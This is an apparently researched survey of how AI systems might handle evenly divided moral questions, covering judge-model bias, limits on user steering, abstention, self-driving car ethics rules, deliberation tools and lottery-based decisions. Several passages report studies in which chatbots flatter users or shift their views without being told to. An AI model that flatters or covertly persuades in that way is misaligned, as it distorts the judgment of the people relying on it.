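The models were generally most neutral when they answered the questions themselves. When they compared two arguments directly, they took sides more often on every dataset. Debates also reduced neutrality on most kinds of question, although the Llama models became more neutral on a few. Scoring the arguments separately gave mixed results. The researchers conclude that training models to write nuanced answers may create only a "facade of neutrality".

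Some of this difference may come from the tasks. A judge may prefer one argument because it finds it better written, and the instructions asked judges to consider qualities such as relevance and depth. The researchers limited the arguments' length and varied their order to reduce other influences. In the debates, the share of ties depended mostly on which model was judging and hardly at all on which models were debating. This suggests that some models are more likely than others to pick a winner, whatever the arguments. How neutral the models' own answers were also depended partly on the prompt. GPT-4o often chose a side in an initial test that had no explicit neutral option. The five models are now old, so the results are better evidence that developers should test each task separately than of how current models behave.

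This matters for training because developers increasingly use language models instead of people to compare replies. Suppose the public is evenly divided on assisted dying, but the judge model prefers the reply in favour 80 percent of the time. Typical training settings would amplify that preference, as they amplify a majority among human raters. An initially balanced chatbot would end up arguing for legalisation almost every time. The developer might not expect this, because the judge could give a balanced answer when asked directly about assisted dying.

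A model that grades student essays could have the same problem. A school could check by submitting pairs of equally well-argued essays on opposite sides and seeing whether one side consistently gets higher marks. Asking the model for its opinion would not be enough.

Agents, AI systems that carry out tasks instead of only answering questions, often have to choose between options. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) argues that pluralism is particularly important for them because they often represent several parties at once. The hospital system might describe both rules for allocating beds fairly, yet lean towards one when it ranks two patients. In the tests by Radharapu and colleagues, models acting as judges often favoured saving more lives in moral dilemmas. A system with a similar tendency might prefer the patient who would gain more years of life.

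Even a perfectly neutral description of the two rules would not decide who gets the next bed. Steering would not decide it either, because the patients would ask for different rules. Matching the public's preferences would mean choosing which rule applies to each bed by chance or by some other schedule. Bao and colleagues add that some choices about the AI itself, such as a shared safety policy, can't preserve every disagreement indefinitely. The hospital and the developer both need a legitimate way to reach one decision.

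### Who sets the limits on steering

Like a car with a personal ethics setting, a chatbot that argues for whichever side its user chooses can affect other people when the user acts on its replies or publishes them. Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues (2023), in *Personalisation within bounds*, give the example of someone who adapts a model to produce large numbers of misogynistic comments for social media. They also warn that personalised models could reinforce users' biases and divide society, as each person sees less of what others believe. Much of their evidence for this comes from social media and search engines, because few people had used a personalised chatbot in 2023.

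Kirk and colleagues propose three levels of control:

- The company that provides the model must block content that is very likely to be illegal, such as threats of violence.
- That company, or one that builds a product with the model, can add its own restrictions and requirements.
- Users can choose anything that the first two levels allow.

The second level can require things as well as forbid them. Kirk and colleagues suggest that a company could make even a personalised model present several viewpoints on contentious topics, such as whether cannabis should be legal. A chatbot could write the case for assisted dying in the style the user prefers, then briefly give the main objections. This would reduce the risk of flattery while still letting users explore their own side in depth. The added objections would annoy someone who only needs a speech for one side of a debate, so the company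 might make an exception for such requests.

These limits give a great deal of power to whoever sets them. A restriction in a widely used model applies to every product built on it, and Kirk and colleagues call this both an opportunity and a threat. They also acknowledge that any choice of limits is a contentious value judgment. For example, they would allow models to express different political views within liberal democratic values, but not fascist views.

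Later writers disagree about where the limits should come from. *Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws* (2026) would allow steering only above an "objective floor" of values. It argues that even coherent and locally legitimate preferences can make a society function badly. It also argues that if people who reject the floor help negotiate it, the procedure may endorse their values. *Positive Alignment* (2026) puts more emphasis on variety, proposing that the documents governing a model's behaviour define a range of acceptable responses, list the perspectives that must appear, and provide ways to make underrepresented ones visible.

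A floor works well for things that nearly everyone rejects, such as threats of violence, but it is less useful when people disagree about whether a question should be left to users. Opponents who see assisted dying as the killing of vulnerable people would object to letting users steer a chatbot towards it, just as they would with other kinds of killing. The developer could then face an even split over the limits too, as regulators might when setting a cap on the ethical knob.

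## When should an AI hold back or leave the decision to others?

A developer can also decide that the AI should abstain or defer on a divided question. Someone still has to decide eventually, and there are consequences in the meantime. In Britain, the government took no side on the assisted dying bill and left it to members of parliament. When the House of Commons voted the bill down in September 2026, the existing ban stayed in force, as opponents wanted.

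### Who decides instead

| What the AI does | Who then decides | What happens in the meantime |
|---|---|---|
| Declines to give its own view | The user | The user relies on whatever information they have |
| Keeps the existing practice | Whoever set that practice | One side may keep getting the rule it prefers |
| Asks the person affected | That person, if they can answer | Action waits, or follows a default in an emergency |
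| Follows existing law | Lawmakers and courts | The law applies, unless it doesn't cover the question |
| Returns the question to a public body or to further discussion | That body, or the people taking part | Someone has to choose a provisional rule |

Declining to give a view is easiest for a chatbot. It can explain both positions on assisted dying without saying which it favours, and the user loses little. Asking the affected person works well when a decision mostly concerns one person, such as a patient who may not want intensive care. It doesn't help when two patients want the last bed or when one of them is unconscious, and there is no time to ask anyone when a self-driving car is about to hit someone.

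The hospital could follow the law, but both of the rules it is considering might be legal. It could refer the question to an ethics committee or a legislature, but beds will come free before either decides. Whoever picks the rule used in the meantime has real power, especially if the committee never reports. A hospital that defers should therefore set a date for the decision and say who chose the interim rule.

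### Why leave it to people

One reason to hold back is legitimacy. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), which discusses the company's document on how its models should behave, says that OpenAI aims to benefit humanity but does not want its models to pursue that goal autonomously. They should follow a chain of command made up of OpenAI, the developers who build on its models, and users, even when some people disagree with the result. A model that pursued humanity's benefit on its own would have to decide which half of a divided public was right about it. The chain of command avoids this, but it puts a company that the public didn't elect at the top.

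Another reason to hold back is that one system can influence very many people. Sebastian Krügel, Andreas Ostermaier and Matthias Uhl tested this in *ChatGPT's inconsistent moral advice influences users' judgment* (2023). ChatGPT had given them answers both for and against sacrificing one person to save five. They showed each of 767 Americans one of these answers along with a dilemma, then asked for the person's own judgment. People tended to follow the advice, even when they knew it came from a chatbot. When saving the five meant pushing a stranger off a bridge, the advice reversed the majority's verdict. Yet 80 percent of participants said they would have reached the same judgment without it.

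Later experiments have mostly studied political opinions. *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence* (2025), by Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues, covered nearly 77,000 people, 19 language models and 707 political issues. Additional training for persuasion made models up to 51 percent more persuasive, and changes to their instructions made them up to 27 percent more so. The methods that increased persuasion also tended to make the models less accurate. Because the models were set up to persuade, the results show how persuasive a developer could make a model but don't measure the effect of an ordinary conversation.

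Yujin Potter and colleagues studied something closer to an ordinary conversation in *Hidden Persuaders* (2024). They had 935 registered American voters discuss the presidential candidates with a language model. Nobody had told the models to support either side, but the Democratic candidate's lead among participants grew from 0.7 to 4.6 percentage points.

Even a small persuasive effect matters when the public is almost evenly divided. Suppose 49 percent of people want to legalise assisted dying and 51 percent don't. If 40 percent of the population consults a chatbot that argues for legalisation, and it persuades one in 20 of the opponents who consult it, about 1.02 percent of the population changes sides, which gives legalisation a majority.

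A chatbot that leaves a decision to the user still influences it if it simply agrees with them. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), Myra Cheng and colleagues ran two experiments with 1,604 people on conflicts with others, including some from the participants' own lives. People who received flattering replies became more convinced they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated those replies as better. A chatbot that abstains therefore has to avoid endorsing the user's side as well as its own.

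### Acting only where people would agree

In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed a goal for a future AI far more capable than people. The AI would work out people's "extrapolated volition", which is what they would want if they knew more, thought faster, were more the people they wished they were, and had grown up further together. It would act on these wishes rather than on what people want now, and only where the wishes cohere, meaning that many people's wishes strongly agree and there is no strong disagreement.

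Yudkowsky suggests that coherence depends on how strong and clear a preference is, as well as how many people hold it, so a weak and muddled preference among 60 percent of humanity might lose to a strong and clear one among 10 percent. He also wants the AI to need stronger agreement to do something than to prevent it. If people's wiser selves would warn that they were about to make a mistake, the AI could act on weaker agreement than it would need to impose a positive plan that people don't yet understand.

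The proposal distinguishes between two kinds of even split on assisted dying. If people disagree only because they have different beliefs about coercion or palliative care, better information would bring them to agree, and the AI could act on that agreement. If they would still disagree after learning all the facts and thinking carefully, their wishes don't cohere, and the AI would leave the question to them. The AI would need to know how much of the disagreement would survive, which nobody can calculate, but it would not need a tiebreak. The designers would also have to choose how far to extrapolate and what counts as a wiser version of someone, and people on opposite sides of assisted dying could disagree about those choices too.

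Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2024), in *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence*, argue that societies contain substantial disagreement that no argument will remove, and that they stay together because they have ways of resolving conflicts. They think this kind of proposal wrongly assumes that people share some deep objective and that their disagreements are ultimately misunderstandings. An AI that aims at a shared objective may therefore end up imposing one group's values on others. This is a strong objection to assuming that people's wishes would converge. It is weaker against a system that actually stops where wishes don't converge, although such a system would still depend on courts, elections and other institutions to handle what it left alone.

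*Collective Constitutional AI*, a 2023 project by Anthropic and the nonprofit Collective Intelligence Project, used a similar filter on a much smaller scale. The two organisations asked about 1,000 Americans to help write rules for a language model. Participants contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes on one another's proposals through Polis, an online tool for finding points of agreement.

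Polis sorted the participants into two groups according to how they voted. The researchers then ranked the statements by group-aware consensus, which is roughly the share of one group that agrees multiplied by the share of the other:

consensus score = share of group A that agrees × share of group B that agrees

A statement with 90 percent support in one group and 80 percent in the other scores 0.72 (0.9 × 0.8). If the groups are equal in size and the total is split 50–50, the score is at most 0.25, when each group is also split 50–50. If one group is 90 percent in favour and the other 10 percent, the score is 0.09. The researchers kept the highest-scoring statements, so evenly divided ones could not be selected.

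The statements the researchers left out included ones about whether an AI should put the common good ahead of individual rights, or individual liberty ahead of collective welfare. Participants did agree on a rule favouring balanced information that reflects all sides. A model trained on the resulting principles showed less social bias on a standard test than one trained on Anthropic's own principles, and performed about as well on tests of language and mathematics.

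Leaving a divided statement out of a model's rules does not make the model neutral about it. A model without a rule on liberty and welfare still has to answer questions about lockdowns or seat belts, and its answers depend on its other training. Filtering out divided statements is a good way to find rules that both groups can accept, but a developer who also wants the model to abstain on divided questions has to train it to do so and check the results.

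### What developers tell their models to do

OpenAI's published rules treat declining to take sides very differently from refusing to discuss a subject. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* encourages models to answer politically or culturally sensitive questions thoughtfully, without promoting an agenda. According to McKay, in *7 Key Takeaways from OpenAI’s New Model Spec Update*, the rules count refusing to discuss a topic as an agenda too. A chatbot that changed the subject whenever someone asked about assisted dying would break the rules.

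The blogger thezvi, in *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, lists "assume an objective point of view" as a user-level rule, which means that users can override it. Someone preparing for a debate could therefore ask for a one-sided speech. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) rules out using the models to manipulate people, undermine human autonomy or erode participation in civic processes. OpenAI updated the document on August 18, 2026, and its *Model Release Notes* (2026) mention small edits and changes on conversations with teenagers, false premises and the limits of models' abilities, but no change to how models should treat contested moral or political questions.

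Under Anthropic's constitution, Claude should likewise default to giving balanced information on contested questions, using neutral terms and not volunteering its own opinions on divisive issues. If a user asks directly, Claude can decline to give its view while acknowledging that it has one. This reticence applies mainly where informed people disagree because their values differ or the evidence is ambiguous. Where the evidence is clear, Claude should say so even if the answer is unwelcome.

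Anthropic had put some of this into practice earlier. Fortune (2025) reported that the company's instructions told Claude to avoid unsolicited political opinions and persuasive rhetoric, and to be able to pass the "Ideological Turing Test". A model passes if it can describe a position so well that the position's supporters would accept the description as their own. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model from September 2025, scored 94 percent for even-handedness in an evaluation that Anthropic designed and ran itself.

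Integrity Institute's *Claude’s AI Constitution Series* objects to comparing Claude with a trusted professional. A doctor or judge who uses discretion badly can lose a licence or face other consequences, but Claude has no licence or liability. Abstaining reduces the problem because it leaves less to the model's discretion, but the model still has to judge which questions are contested. It misleads users if it treats a settled factual question as a dispute over values, and it takes a side if it treats a dispute over values as a settled factual question. Developers could make these judgments easier to challenge by publishing examples of questions on which they expect the model to abstain.

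### When holding back also has victims

The main objection to holding back is that inaction has consequences too. Suppose a self-driving car can go straight, with a 90 percent chance of killing a pedestrian, or swerve, with a 50 percent chance of killing its passenger. If the developer refuses to take a side and the car stays on course by default, the developer has in effect chosen going straight. In 100 such accidents, that would kill about 90 pedestrians, while swerving would kill about 50 passengers.

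Defenders of inaction can reply that killing is worse than letting someone die. This argument is weak for a self-driving car, because someone chose the car's behaviour in advance. It works better for a chatbot that keeps quiet, because the chatbot usually didn't create the user's problem.

A better reply is that inaction doesn't always increase the number of victims. If going straight would certainly kill the pedestrian and swerving would certainly kill the passenger, one person dies either way. The population is divided over who that should be, and taking a side saves no lives overall. But in the example with unequal risks, staying on course causes about 40 more deaths per 100 accidents than swerving. The case for holding back therefore gets weaker as the difference in expected harm grows.

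Inaction can also be more predictable. People near a road can anticipate a car that brakes in its lane more easily than one that may swerve onto the pavement. A faulty sensor reading also does less damage if it can't send the car towards someone new. These are reasons to think staying in the lane is often safer, but they don't justify staying there when the developer has good evidence that it isn't.

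The hospital needs a provisional rule even if it has good reasons not to choose a permanent one. If it leaves a bed empty while it waits for the public to agree, a patient whom either rule would have saved may die.

### Cars with no ethics setting

Bracanović argues that self-driving cars should have no ethics setting, meaning no program for choosing one human life over another. He accepts that a mandatory setting that minimised harm would save the most lives, but he thinks the moral damage would be too great, partly because the state would be using some people merely as a means to save others. He imagines a committee that can freeze time during an accident and calmly decide whom to sacrifice. If the committee never consulted the people affected, it would wrong them, even though its members were human and had plenty of time.

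Bracanović's other argument is that a mandatory setting would frighten people. Many utilitarians, who judge actions by their consequences, reject schemes like the survival lottery because nobody would feel safe. He expects a similar reaction to cars that might sacrifice anyone who crossed the road at the wrong moment, and he points out that traffic affects a large part of the population every day. People already accept a risk of death on the road, and a mandatory setting would reduce it, but he replies that they may care more about making their own decisions or protecting their families than about the statistics. He offers no evidence of how frightened people would be.

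Removing the setting also leads to deaths, though he argues that it leads to fewer than letting owners choose selfish settings. Whether this is true depends on who is usually at risk. Suppose a car with one passenger must kill either the passenger or three pedestrians. Going straight kills the pedestrians in half of the accidents and the passenger in the other half.

| People at risk | Always protects its passengers | Always stays on course | Minimises deaths |
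|---|---|---|---|
| One passenger, three pedestrians | 3 deaths on average | 2 | 1 |
| Three passengers, one pedestrian | 1 death on average | 2 | 1 |

Staying on course does better than a selfish setting in the first row and worse in the second. If the two situations are equally common, both approaches result in two deaths on average. So his claim needs the additional assumption that accidents usually endanger more people outside the car than inside it.

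A more serious problem for a divided public is that, without a setting, the layout of the road determines which half gets its way. In the running example, the pedestrian is straight ahead, so a car that stays on course does what the passenger's half of the population wants. If a lorry were ahead and the pedestrian stood to one side, the same car would do what the other half wants. Staying on course doesn't consistently favour either half, but it is still a rule that somebody has to program.

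### Rule 9 and German law

The Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving (2017), appointed by Germany's transport minister, concluded that a genuine choice between one life and another depends on the particular situation, so nobody can program it in a way that is "ethically unquestionable". It was also wary of moving the choice from the driver to a programmer. A driver on a hillside road might decide to go over the cliff to avoid some children. If the state or a programmer made that decision in advance, even if it was the right one, the driver would no longer be acting autonomously.

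Rule 9 of the report covers unavoidable accidents:

- A car must not distinguish between people by features such as age, gender, or physical or mental condition.
- It must not offset victims against one another.
- General programming to reduce the number of injuries may be justifiable.
- People who take part in creating the risks of traffic must not sacrifice people who don't.

The ban on offsetting victims and the permission to reduce injuries seem to conflict. The commission tried to reconcile them by comparing cars to compulsory vaccination. Vaccination lowers everyone's risk, although it will harm a few people whom nobody can identify beforehand. Programming that lowers every road user's risk equally could be acceptable for the same reason. But the commission refused to conclude that a car may sacrifice one person to save several. It thought the answer might be different if all of them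 were already in imminent danger, but its members could not agree on this and recommended further study.

Commission member Christoph Lütge applied the rules to a similar case in Technical University of Munich's *Programmers should not decide who lives and who dies*. If a child appears on a narrow path with a cliff on one side and a drop on the other, he says, programmers can't decide to sacrifice the driver, so the car can only brake as hard as possible. He suggests that a neutral body should keep a catalogue of such scenarios with common standards, so manufacturers don't each choose their own. In the running example, his answer would mostly endanger the pedestrian. The report's rule against sacrificing uninvolved people favors the pedestrian instead, at least one standing on the pavement. It is debatable whether a pedestrian crossing the road is involved in the risk.

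The German parliament wrote only part of this into its 2021 act on autonomous driving. The government's bill, *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Änderung des Straßenverkehrsgesetzes und des Pflichtversicherungsgesetzes* (Deutscher Bundestag, 2021), required a system that avoids and reduces damage, gives human life the highest priority and doesn't weigh lives by personal characteristics. The act kept these requirements, but it neither bans offsetting victims against one another nor requires cars to save the larger group. The commission had left that question to further study and the legislature didn't settle it, so in practice the decision fell to manufacturers.

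A 2022 decree partly settled the dispute between the passenger and the pedestrian. When a car can protect its occupants only by endangering people outside, it must not treat those people's protection as less important. An EU regulation from the same year contains a similar rule for fully automated vehicles. Always putting the passenger first is therefore illegal, and a personal ethics setting above 0.5 seems to be too. But the rule doesn't require the car to put the pedestrian first, as the other half of the population would prefer.

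The German bill also shows that deferring to a human works better when the car can stop and wait for an answer, which it can't do in an unavoidable crash. If a car could continue only by breaking a traffic law, for example because a parked van blocks the lane, it must first put itself into a state of minimal risk. It then suggests possible manoeuvres to a human supervisor, who decides whether to allow one. The car must not follow an instruction that would endanger people.

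There is little experience with any of these rules so far. According to *Autonomes Fahren* (2026), a briefing from the German parliament's research service, cars that can drive without constant supervision had not entered the German market in significant numbers by May 2026. Earlier that year, Mercedes-Benz and BMW had announced that they would drop their systems for such driving because of high costs and low demand.

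### Whether discussion narrows a split

Returning a question to the public is more attractive if discussion brings people closer together. Google DeepMind researchers tested this with the "Habermas Machine", a system named after Jürgen Habermas, a German philosopher who stressed reasoned public debate, and described it in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler et al., 2024). The experiments involved 5,734 people, mostly in small groups in the United Kingdom.

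Each group went through several steps:

1. Everyone privately wrote down their opinion on a question.
2. A language model drafted several statements that might express the group's shared view.
3. Another model predicted how each person would rank the drafts, and a voting rule combined the predictions to pick the best ones.
4. Participants ranked these statements and wrote criticisms of the winner.
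5. The system used the criticisms to write revised statements, and the group chose again.

Participants preferred the system's statements to those of human mediators 56 percent of the time. The mediators were ordinary participants, so we can't infer much from this about how the system compares with a trained professional. Analysis of the texts suggested that the revised statements gave noticeable weight to minority criticisms.

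Agreement within the groups also rose by about eight percentage points on average. For an evenly divided question, this is like four people in 100 changing sides, which turns a 50–50 split into 54–46. The researchers replicated the main results with a demographically representative online assembly of 200 people.

A shift of this size would decide a vote but leave nearly half the population on the losing side. The statements may be more useful than the shift. People who disagree about legalising assisted dying might all accept a statement that calls for better palliative care and, if the law changes, strict checks for coercion. A public body could act on those points while the main dispute continued. The system is limited as a mediator, though, because it doesn't check participants' facts or keep them on the subject.

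Better discussion does not always change people's positions. In 2023, Lisa Argyle and colleagues reported an experiment in which 1,574 Americans discussed gun control online with someone who disagreed. For some, a language model suggested more polite or understanding ways to phrase their messages. The suggestions improved the conversations and made people more willing to respect the other side's views, but they didn't systematically change opinions about guns.

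Andrew Konya and colleagues (2025) later tried related methods on a much harder conflict. Between April and July 2024, they worked with about 138 Israeli and Palestinian peacebuilders, using language models and repeated rounds of voting to find statements that both sides supported. At least 84 percent of each side agreed with each of the final statements, which included demands to world leaders. The participants already worked for peace, so the general public would probably agree less.

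People can also discuss such questions without AI. In 2022 and 2023, France brought together 184 citizens, chosen by lot, to debate the end of life over nine weekends. About three-quarters of those who voted supported some form of assisted dying, subject to conditions. Parliament kept the power to decide, and the existing law stayed in force during the debate.

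## Should an AI decide by chance?

France used chance to choose who would debate the end of life, but an AI could also use chance to make the decision itself. A fair coin gives two options an equal chance, however many people support each. A weighted lottery gives each option a chance equal to its share of support, so at 51–49 the larger side wins 51 percent of the time. One way to run one is to collect everyone's votes, draw one at random and follow it. A maximal lottery, which some researchers recommend for training language models, involves much less chance than its name suggests.

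### Maximal lotteries

A maximal lottery is a set of probabilities that no other set beats on average. To compare two lotteries, let each pick an option, then count how many more voters prefer the first pick to the second. Suppose 51 of 100 voters prefer option A and 49 prefer option B. Compare a lottery that picks A with probability *p* to one that always picks A. They tie whenever both pick A, and the first loses by two votes whenever it picks B. Its average margin is therefore

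*p* × 0 + (1 − *p*) × (−2) = −2(1 − *p*)

This is negative unless *p* is 1, so the only maximal lottery picks A every time. The same is true of any majority, however small. *Context-dependent agent evaluation with orthogonal equilibrium learning* (2026) explains that when there are more options, one that beats every other gets all the probability. At exactly 50–50, every margin is zero, so every lottery is maximal, and the developer still has to choose one, such as a fair coin.

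Maximal lotteries also use chance when majorities form a cycle. In the earlier example with three hospital rules, each of which lost to another by two-thirds to one-third, the maximal lottery gives each rule a one-in-three chance. If the margins differ, each rule's chance is proportional to the margin between the other two. Suppose years gained beats immediate danger by 2 points, immediate danger beats first come, first served by 20 points, and first come, first served beats years gained by 10 points. The chances are then 20/32 for years gained, 10/32 for immediate danger and 2/32 for first come, first served.

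*Aggregation Rules Induced by KL-Regularised Preference Dynamics on Networks* (2026) describes a maximal lottery as the equilibrium of a two-player game in which each player's payoff is the share of people who prefer that player's pick, minus one half. Halpern and colleagues explain that Nash learning from human feedback, a training method based on this game, works directly from people's comparisons without first reducing them to one score per answer.

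Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues (2025) prove in *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* that Nash learning approximates a maximal lottery. They also tested a related method on Gemma 2 2b, a small language model, by having it name a favourite colour. For each experiment, they invented a population and generated 2,048 comparisons from its preferences. They then trained one copy of the model with standard RLHF and another with the maximal-lottery method.

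| Invented population | Answer after standard RLHF | Answer after the maximal-lottery method |
|---|---|---|
| Three in five prefer blue to red, two in five red to blue | Almost always blue | Almost always blue |
| Three in five rank blue, red, green; two in five rank red, green, blue | Almost always red | Almost always blue |
| A third each rank red, blue, green; green, red, blue; and blue, green, red | Always green | Each colour about a third of the time |

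Adding green, which nobody ranks first, changed the RLHF model's answer from blue to red because RLHF tends to favour the answer that wins the most comparisons overall. If all five people compare every pair of colours, red wins seven times, blue six and green two. In the last population the colours are exactly tied, so the RLHF model's choice of green was arbitrary.

The experiment shows that the method can follow a majority more reliably than RLHF, at least with invented voters and one-word answers. The method does not help the losing side of a two-way split, since the 40 percent who preferred red almost never got it. A developer who wants to give a 49 percent minority some influence needs a different lottery.

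Maximal lotteries are also unstable when opinion is close. *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries* (2026) points out that a small change in the population can change the result considerably, and proposes choosing the lottery that does best in the worst plausible case. Suppose a poll can't tell whether A leads by two points or trails by two. A lottery that picks A with probability *p* loses by an average of 2(1 − *p*) points if A leads and 2*p* points if A trails. The larger of these losses is smallest when *p* is one half, so this approach leads to a fair coin flip when the split is too close to measure.

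### One draw or many

A hospital could hold one weighted lottery between its two rules and apply the winner to every bed, or it could draw again each time the rules would pick different patients. Over 1,000 beds where the rules disagree, the rule with 51 percent support would decide 510 on average either way. But a single draw would give it all 1,000 or none, while a new draw each time would usually give it between about 480 and 540.

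With a single draw, patients and doctors know the rule in advance, and two patients in the same condition get the same treatment. But the losing side is in the same position as under majority rule, except that its opponents won by luck. Repeated draws give both sides some of what they want, but similar patients get different treatment. Some decisions, such as whether to legalise assisted dying throughout a country, allow only one draw at a time.

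It also matters whether the hospital draws between the rules or between the patients. If it draws between the rules, a patient whom both rules favour always gets the bed, whereas in a draw between the patients, that patient could lose to someone whom neither rule favours. Drawing between the rules therefore limits chance to the cases that people disagree about.

Philosophers disagree about how to judge lotteries for goods that become available over time. According to *Fairness and Chance in Diachronic Lotteries* (Le Blevennec, 2023), Gerard Vong thinks a lottery suited to a single moment can be unfair in such cases. A hospital has this problem because patients who arrive on different days can't all enter the same draw.

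### What chance costs the majority

If a share *s* of the population supports the larger side, majority rule satisfies that share every time. A weighted lottery satisfies *s* of the people with probability *s*, and 1 − *s* of them with probability 1 − *s*, so the average is

*s*² + (1 − *s*)²

A fair coin satisfies half on average, whatever the split.

| Split | Majority rule | Weighted lottery | Fair coin |
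|---|---|---|---|
| 51–49 | 51% | 50.02% | 50% |
| 60–40 | 60% | 52% | 50% |
| 70–30 | 70% | 58% | 50% |
| 90–10 | 90% | 82% | 50% |

At 51–49, a weighted lottery satisfies, on average, about one percentage point fewer people than majority rule. In a country with 50 million adults, that is about 490,000 people. At 70–30 the difference is 12 points, which is much harder to justify.

Under a weighted lottery, the minority sometimes wins. If the same 49 percent vote together on ten decisions, they lose all ten under majority rule. Under the lottery, they win 4.9 on average and have a 99.9 percent chance (1 − 0.51¹⁰) of winning at least one. A group with 10 percent support would have a 65 percent chance.

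This arithmetic includes only satisfied preferences and leaves out how much harm each option does. In the earlier car example, going straight endangers the pedestrian more than swerving endangers the passenger. Tossing a coin would kill about 70 people per 100 accidents, compared with about 50 if the car always swerved. Deciding by chance causes additional deaths unless the two risks are equal.

### Taking turns

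A lottery doesn't guarantee anyone a fair share of wins. The 49 percent in the example have about a 6 percent chance of winning two or fewer of the ten decisions. If the two sides took turns, each would win exactly five.

Taking turns can be manipulated because everyone can see whose turn is next. A doctor who knows that the next bed will go to the patient in the most danger could delay or hurry a request to suit a particular patient. In *Democracy, Political Equality, and Majority Rule*, Saunders (2010) has a similar worry that political groups would each try to make important decisions come up on their own turn. Saunders also doubts that turns could work when the groups aren't fixed.

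A hospital could avoid much of this by preparing a list of 100 slots, 51 for one rule and 49 for the other, and shuffling it. Medical researchers do something similar when they assign patients to treatments in randomised blocks. Each rule gets its exact share over the whole list, but staff can't tell which rule comes next unless they see the list or keep count until near the end.

Another approach is to give more votes to people who have lost before. Suppose everyone starts with one vote, gains another after each loss and goes back to one after a win. With a 70–30 split, the larger side wins the first decision by 70 to 30 and the second by 70 to 60. The smaller side then wins the third by 90 to 70. This pattern of wins repeats, so 30 percent of the population wins a third of the decisions. At 51–49, the two sides alternate.

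Rules like this, which social choice theorists call perpetual voting, don't need fixed groups, because they track each person's losses. But someone who doesn't care about a decision can vote for the side likely to lose in order to gain influence over a later one that matters to them. The rule in this example also treats every decision as equally important, so a group could win several small ones and lose the one it cared about most.

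### Broome on fairness

Broome (1984), in *Selecting people randomly*, argues that utilitarianism does not adequately explain why random selection can be fair. If two patients would benefit equally from a bed, the total benefit is the same whether the doctor tosses a coin or picks the patient who is a friend, yet most people would think the coin toss fairer.

Piller's *Treating Broome Fairly* explains that, in Broome's theory, fairness requires treating equal claims equally, where a claim is a reason for giving a person something that we owe to that person. When two patients have equal claims to one bed, the only perfectly fair option is to give it to neither. That would waste the bed, so it is usually better to accept some unfairness. A lottery is the next fairest option, because it at least gives the patients equal chances.

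Fairness is only one consideration in this theory, and a large enough benefit can outweigh it. Broome (1998), in *Kamm on fairness*, considers a choice between saving five people and saving one. Broome thinks that a coin toss is the only fair procedure, but that we should save the five without a toss because the greater good outweighs fairness. When a car must kill either its passenger or one pedestrian, and the risks are equal, neither choice offers such a benefit, so the theory supports a coin toss if the two people have equal claims.

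These claims belong to the people in danger, not to the public. A 51 percent majority for protecting the passenger doesn't make the passenger's claim slightly stronger than the pedestrian's. Broome's argument therefore supports equal chances for people with equal claims, whether the public is split 51–49 or 70–30. If their claims differ in strength, fairness requires satisfying them in proportion to that strength, but there is no agreed way to measure it.

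The dispute in the hospital may be partly about what patients have a claim to. Piller points out that if people have a claim to a reasonably long life, a young patient has a stronger claim than an old one, but if they have a claim only to medical treatment, their ages make no difference. People who favour the years-gained rule could accept the first view and their opponents the second, and Broome's theory doesn't settle which is right.

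### Saunders on lottery voting

Saunders gives a different argument for lottery voting, based on fairness to voters. Democracy requires decisions to respond to what people want, and political equality requires everyone to have an equal chance of influencing them. Lottery voting meets both requirements without majority rule, because every vote is equally likely to decide the outcome. May's theorem does not rule it out, since the theorem applies only to rules that don't use chance.

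In one of Saunders's examples, three-quarters of a society care about saving money and a quarter care about beauty and the environment. They disagree on four decisions, about matters such as pollution and tree planting. Under majority rule, the larger group wins all four. A coin toss would give each group two on average, which seems too many for the smaller group. A lottery weighted by group size would give the larger group three and the smaller group one on average.

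Majority rule still gives people their way more often. Saunders imagines eight people split 5–3 on each of eight decisions. If the five always win, they get their way 40 times in total, and the other three never do. If each side wins in proportion to its size, the total falls to 34, with five wins for each person in the majority and three for each in the minority. Whether this is an improvement depends on how much a fairer distribution is worth.

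Lottery voting also gives both sides a reason to keep persuading people. Under majority rule, a side with 51 percent support gains only some security from reaching 60 percent. In a weighted lottery, its chance of winning rises by nine points. Likewise, a polling error of two points changes that chance by only two points.

Saunders acknowledges that the defence has limits. Lottery voting is most attractive when a persistent minority would otherwise always lose. When the sides change from one issue to the next, majority rule is also fair and satisfies more people. Lottery voting is also better suited to conflicts of interest or opinion than to factual disputes, and to cases where no option is terrible. So it would suit a long series of decisions on which opinion follows party or religion, but there is less reason to use it for a single close decision.

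### Objections to deciding by chance

One objection is that important decisions should have reasons, and a coin toss provides none. A patient who is denied a bed by a coin toss can't learn anything from the result or argue that it was mistaken. But if the reasons on each side are equally strong, any way of choosing will be arbitrary. Vredenburgh (2025), in *Fairness and randomness in decision-making*, argues that the thresholds that turn algorithms' predictions into decisions can also be unfair, and that lotteries would sometimes be fairer. Suppose a hospital admits patients who score at least 70 on a scale with a margin of error of three points. It would admit a patient who scores 70.1 and turn away one who scores 69.9 because of a difference that may not be real.

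A lottery is arbitrary, but unlike choosing by alphabetical order, it does not disadvantage the same people every time. If three hospitals used the same threshold, they would likewise all turn away a patient who fell just short with a score of 69.9. If each instead gave that patient an independent 50 percent chance of being accepted, all three would turn the patient away only one time in eight.

*Scarce Resource Allocations That Rely On Machine Learning* (2024) also argues for randomness in algorithmic decisions. It notes that institutions have already used lotteries to allocate places at public and medical schools and treatments for COVID-19. Those lotteries distributed things in short supply, and it is less clear that they are a good model for settling a disagreement about principles.

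A second objection is that repeated draws treat similar cases differently. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin thought that the law should have integrity, which roughly means following a coherent set of principles. Switching at random between two principles seems to violate this. Saunders replies that majority rule can also produce inconsistent decisions, and that sharing power between groups requires some loss of coherence.

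This reply won't satisfy someone who thinks one option is seriously wrong. Someone who regards assisted dying as killing would not accept a policy that allows it in a random half of cases, and a supporter would not accept denying help in the other half. A lottery is easier to accept when people on both sides see the other option as legitimate, as they might with the two hospital rules.

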